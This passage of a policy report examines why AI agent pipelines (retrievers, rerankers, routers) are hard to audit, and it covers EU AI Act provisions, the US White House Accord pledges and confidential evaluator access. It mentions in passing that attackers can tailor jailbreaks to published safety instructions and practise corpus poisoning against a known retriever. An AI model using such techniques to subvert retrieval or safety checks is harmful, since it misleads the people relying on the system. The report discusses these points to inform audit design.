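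| Employee | The request and the reply | The wording of the request | Everything in between |

The search vendor could see that passage C scored 0.63 and missed the cutoff by 0.01, but it wouldn't know that the agent later changed an account. The laboratory could see the account change but wouldn't know that passage C existed.

Neumann and Singh write that typically no single party can observe all the components. The company that runs the help desk comes closest, because it can record what it sends to each supplier and what it gets back. With those records, it can often find out which component dropped the rule. It usually can't find out why the reranker ranked another page higher, or whether the supplier changed the reranker last week.

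### Three obstacles to an audit

Neumann and Singh name three features that make these supply chains difficult to audit. The first is non-modularity, meaning that combining parts can produce effects that none of them has alone. They borrow the comparison that an ingredient can be lifted out of a salad but not out of a blended soup. The help desk had this problem when its new index and new assistant model were each safe with the older version of the other but dangerous together. If two suppliers had made those changes, each could have shown that its own part passed its tests.

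Opacity, the loss of visibility where data passes from one organisation to another, also affects what an auditor counts as a component. Neumann and Singh point out that a content moderation service can look like one component from outside, while its own staff see a model, several filters and a queue for human review. The help desk's inventory has one row for the router, but the router may contain a difficulty predictor, a safety classifier and a list of fallback models.

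The third obstacle is dynamism, which means the chain changes, sometimes from one request to the next. An agent may search twice for one employee and not at all for another, and a safety router may bring in a model that was not part of earlier tests. Neumann and Singh expect agents to make this worse, since an agent can find and choose its own tools while it works.

Their paper is an argument with a short survey of existing audits, and it has no experiment measuring how often cascades cause harm. It also somewhat understates what researchers can do. Nie and colleagues attacked a retriever, chunking and a reranker together, and Zhou and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and harness. But both groups assembled their own test systems, so they didn't need permission from three suppliers.

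### What open weights solve

A model has open weights if its maker publishes the numbers that training produced. If the help desk used an open assistant model, an auditor could examine its internals and keep an exact copy, which would allow a later replay even if the supplier withdrew that version. An open embedding model would let the auditor calculate the score of any passage, including one that ranked 51st and never appeared in a trace.

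Open weights don't show an auditor the company's index, its value of k or the rules in a hosted router. Neumann and Singh note that even with an open model, the software around it can remain a black box. For example, a hosting company could shorten long inputs before the model receives them. The auditor's own copy would then behave differently despite having the same weights, because it would receive the full text.

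### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

According to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under this division, a duty to test a model doesn't cover the selection components that choose its input.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give certain information to companies that build on their models. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. The help desk's AI laboratory could meet them without seeing the help desk's index.

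The duties on high-risk systems cover the finished system, but most of them haven't started. For uses listed in an annex to the EU AI Act, they were due on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. It was published in the EU's official journal on 24 July and is now in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of these uses. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, the date is 2 August 2028.

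An agent that resets staff passwords probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to the help desk even then. They probably would apply if the company used the same software to screen job applications. If 4,000 people apply and the retriever passes 50 applications to the assistant model, the retriever has already excluded 3,950 people, and a fairness test of the assistant model covers only the remaining 50.

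### Does the Act cover retrievers and routers?

The Act has no separate category for retrievers or routers, so whether it covers them depends on its general wording. The strongest reason to include them is the documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires this documentation to explain how software components "build on or feed into each other", and a retriever feeds into the assistant model. The provider must also describe what the system is designed to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter, which seems to cover how a router trades quality against price.

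The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, support the same reading. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A learned router that predicts which model will answer best could meet that definition on its own. BM25, which applies a fixed formula to word counts, is a harder case, but the provider would still have to describe it because it would be a software component of the larger system.

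An audit requires much more than a description. A provider might write that a search module selects relevant documents and a router picks a suitable model, without showing how often the system omits a needed rule.

Logging could fill part of this gap. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. It lists the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the database the system searched and the input that led to a match. It has no such list for systems that screen job applications, so it is unclear whether their logs must include applicants the retriever rejected.

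It is also unclear when a change to a selection component requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adding documents to an index every day is easy to foresee. Switching to a router that sends applications to a model nobody assessed looks more like a substantial modification, but if the supplier makes the switch, the provider may not know about it.

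Under the Act, the provider is often the company at the end of the chain, because a company counts as a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The company with the job-screening agent would therefore have to document parts that it rents. Article 25, in the 2024 text, partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Of all the rules described here, Article 25 deals most directly with access between companies, but it covers only high-risk systems.

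### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

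The accord set no dates, but officials and the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some when they met on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each company pledged | Due by |
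|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report years later.

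### What the auditors would have to examine

None of these accounts of the accord defines the audit's scope precisely enough to show whether it covers routers or retrievers. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems. An auditor could interpret "deployment" to include the whole product. But the December pledges refer to "model safety", and an auditor who reviewed only model-level evaluations could probably claim to have met them.

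Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the accord doesn't define which auditors are qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same pledge with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that customers can mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

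New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

Even a wide audit of all six companies would leave out much of the help desk's pipeline. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell routers, and MongoDB, which sells embedding models and rerankers, did not sign. The help desk's own company, which controls the index, k and the threshold, made no pledge either.

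The government has a separate framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, but outsiders couldn't use it to settle the question of scope when it was finished in August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, on the day officials were due to brief companies, the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework.

The 2024 generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closer to the pipeline. The profile (NIST AI 600-1) includes the integration of outside components among its risks, with poor vetting of suppliers as one example. It is voluntary and covers generative AI in general, so it isn't a test plan for an agent's retriever or router. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cites the profile among existing guidelines but still calls it "notoriously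 difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

### The case against wide audits

Companies have good reasons to resist giving auditors full access. A router's training data and scoring rules may be what its supplier has to sell, and a search vendor may serve two competing companies. An auditor who reads full traces will also see employees' requests and any confidential documents the search returned.

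Publishing details can also help attackers. Neumann and Singh give the example of safety instructions: once they are public, somebody can design a jailbreak to fit them. Corpus poisoning works best against a known retriever, so if an audit report named the help desk's embedding model, an attacker could practise on that model. Secrecy is only a partial defence, because some planted texts also work on retrievers they weren't prepared for.

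Cost is the most general objection. Desai accepts that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers and leave gaps across the market, and suggests matching the effort to the risk. For the help desk, that might mean closely auditing the few requests that can change an account and lightly auditing questions about printers.

### Confidential access

One remedy is to show sensitive material to an auditor and publish only the conclusions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

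An evaluator with this kind of access might be able to check things that customers can't, such as how many dangerous requests Anthropic's safety classifiers miss, or whether any safeguard acts without notifying the user. But this access doesn't extend to the indexes of Anthropic's customers, so METR couldn't discover that the help desk's search drops passage C.

Readers also have to trust an auditor whose evidence they can't see. In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would justify that trust. The signatories say evaluators shouldn't belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on their findings. They also ask companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

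The letter covers more than what the White House has published. Its scope includes the systems themselves, serious incidents, and companies' deployment and safeguard practices. It also asks evaluators to disclose what access they had. This is easy to do and very useful here, because readers could then tell whether the auditor had examined the router or only the models behind it.

For private documents, Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators collect as little data as possible and anonymise it early, and it expects some companies to insist on tests on their own premises. But anonymising early can spoil a test of a retriever, because replacing an employee's name or department in a request changes the request's embedding, and the search may return different passages. It is safer to run the original request inside the company's systems and let the auditor take away only scores, passage identifiers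 and counts.

### Shared reports

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same router, embedding model and assistant model. If each company audits all three suppliers, they will do 3,000 audits, most of them repeating the same work. If each supplier instead commissions one audit and shares the report with its customers, three audits are enough. SOC 2 reports, which cover a supplier's controls over security and data, already work this way.

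Desai describes a new joint product for AI agents from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and a body called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of the agents, which are repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests are better than a single one, but a fault like the eleven-day one Paul and Nandy describe could begin and end between two tests.

Singapore AISI wants shared reporting standards that allow comparisons between systems, but admits that results depend heavily on where a system is used. To be useful to the help desk, a supplier's report would need to state at least the exact version, the date, the tests, the auditor's access and everything the audit left out. A search vendor might also report how often its reranker drops a needed rule on a standard collection. The help desk couldn't tell from that figure how the reranker would treat its own policies,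 so each of the 1,000 companies would still have to test its own combination of parts.

Most of what those tests need from suppliers is basic information: the version of each part that handled a request, the scores it gave, and notice before it changes. A large customer can demand these in a contract, but a small one usually has to accept standard terms. Outside the EU's high-risk group, the small customer also has no rule like Article 25 to help it get them.
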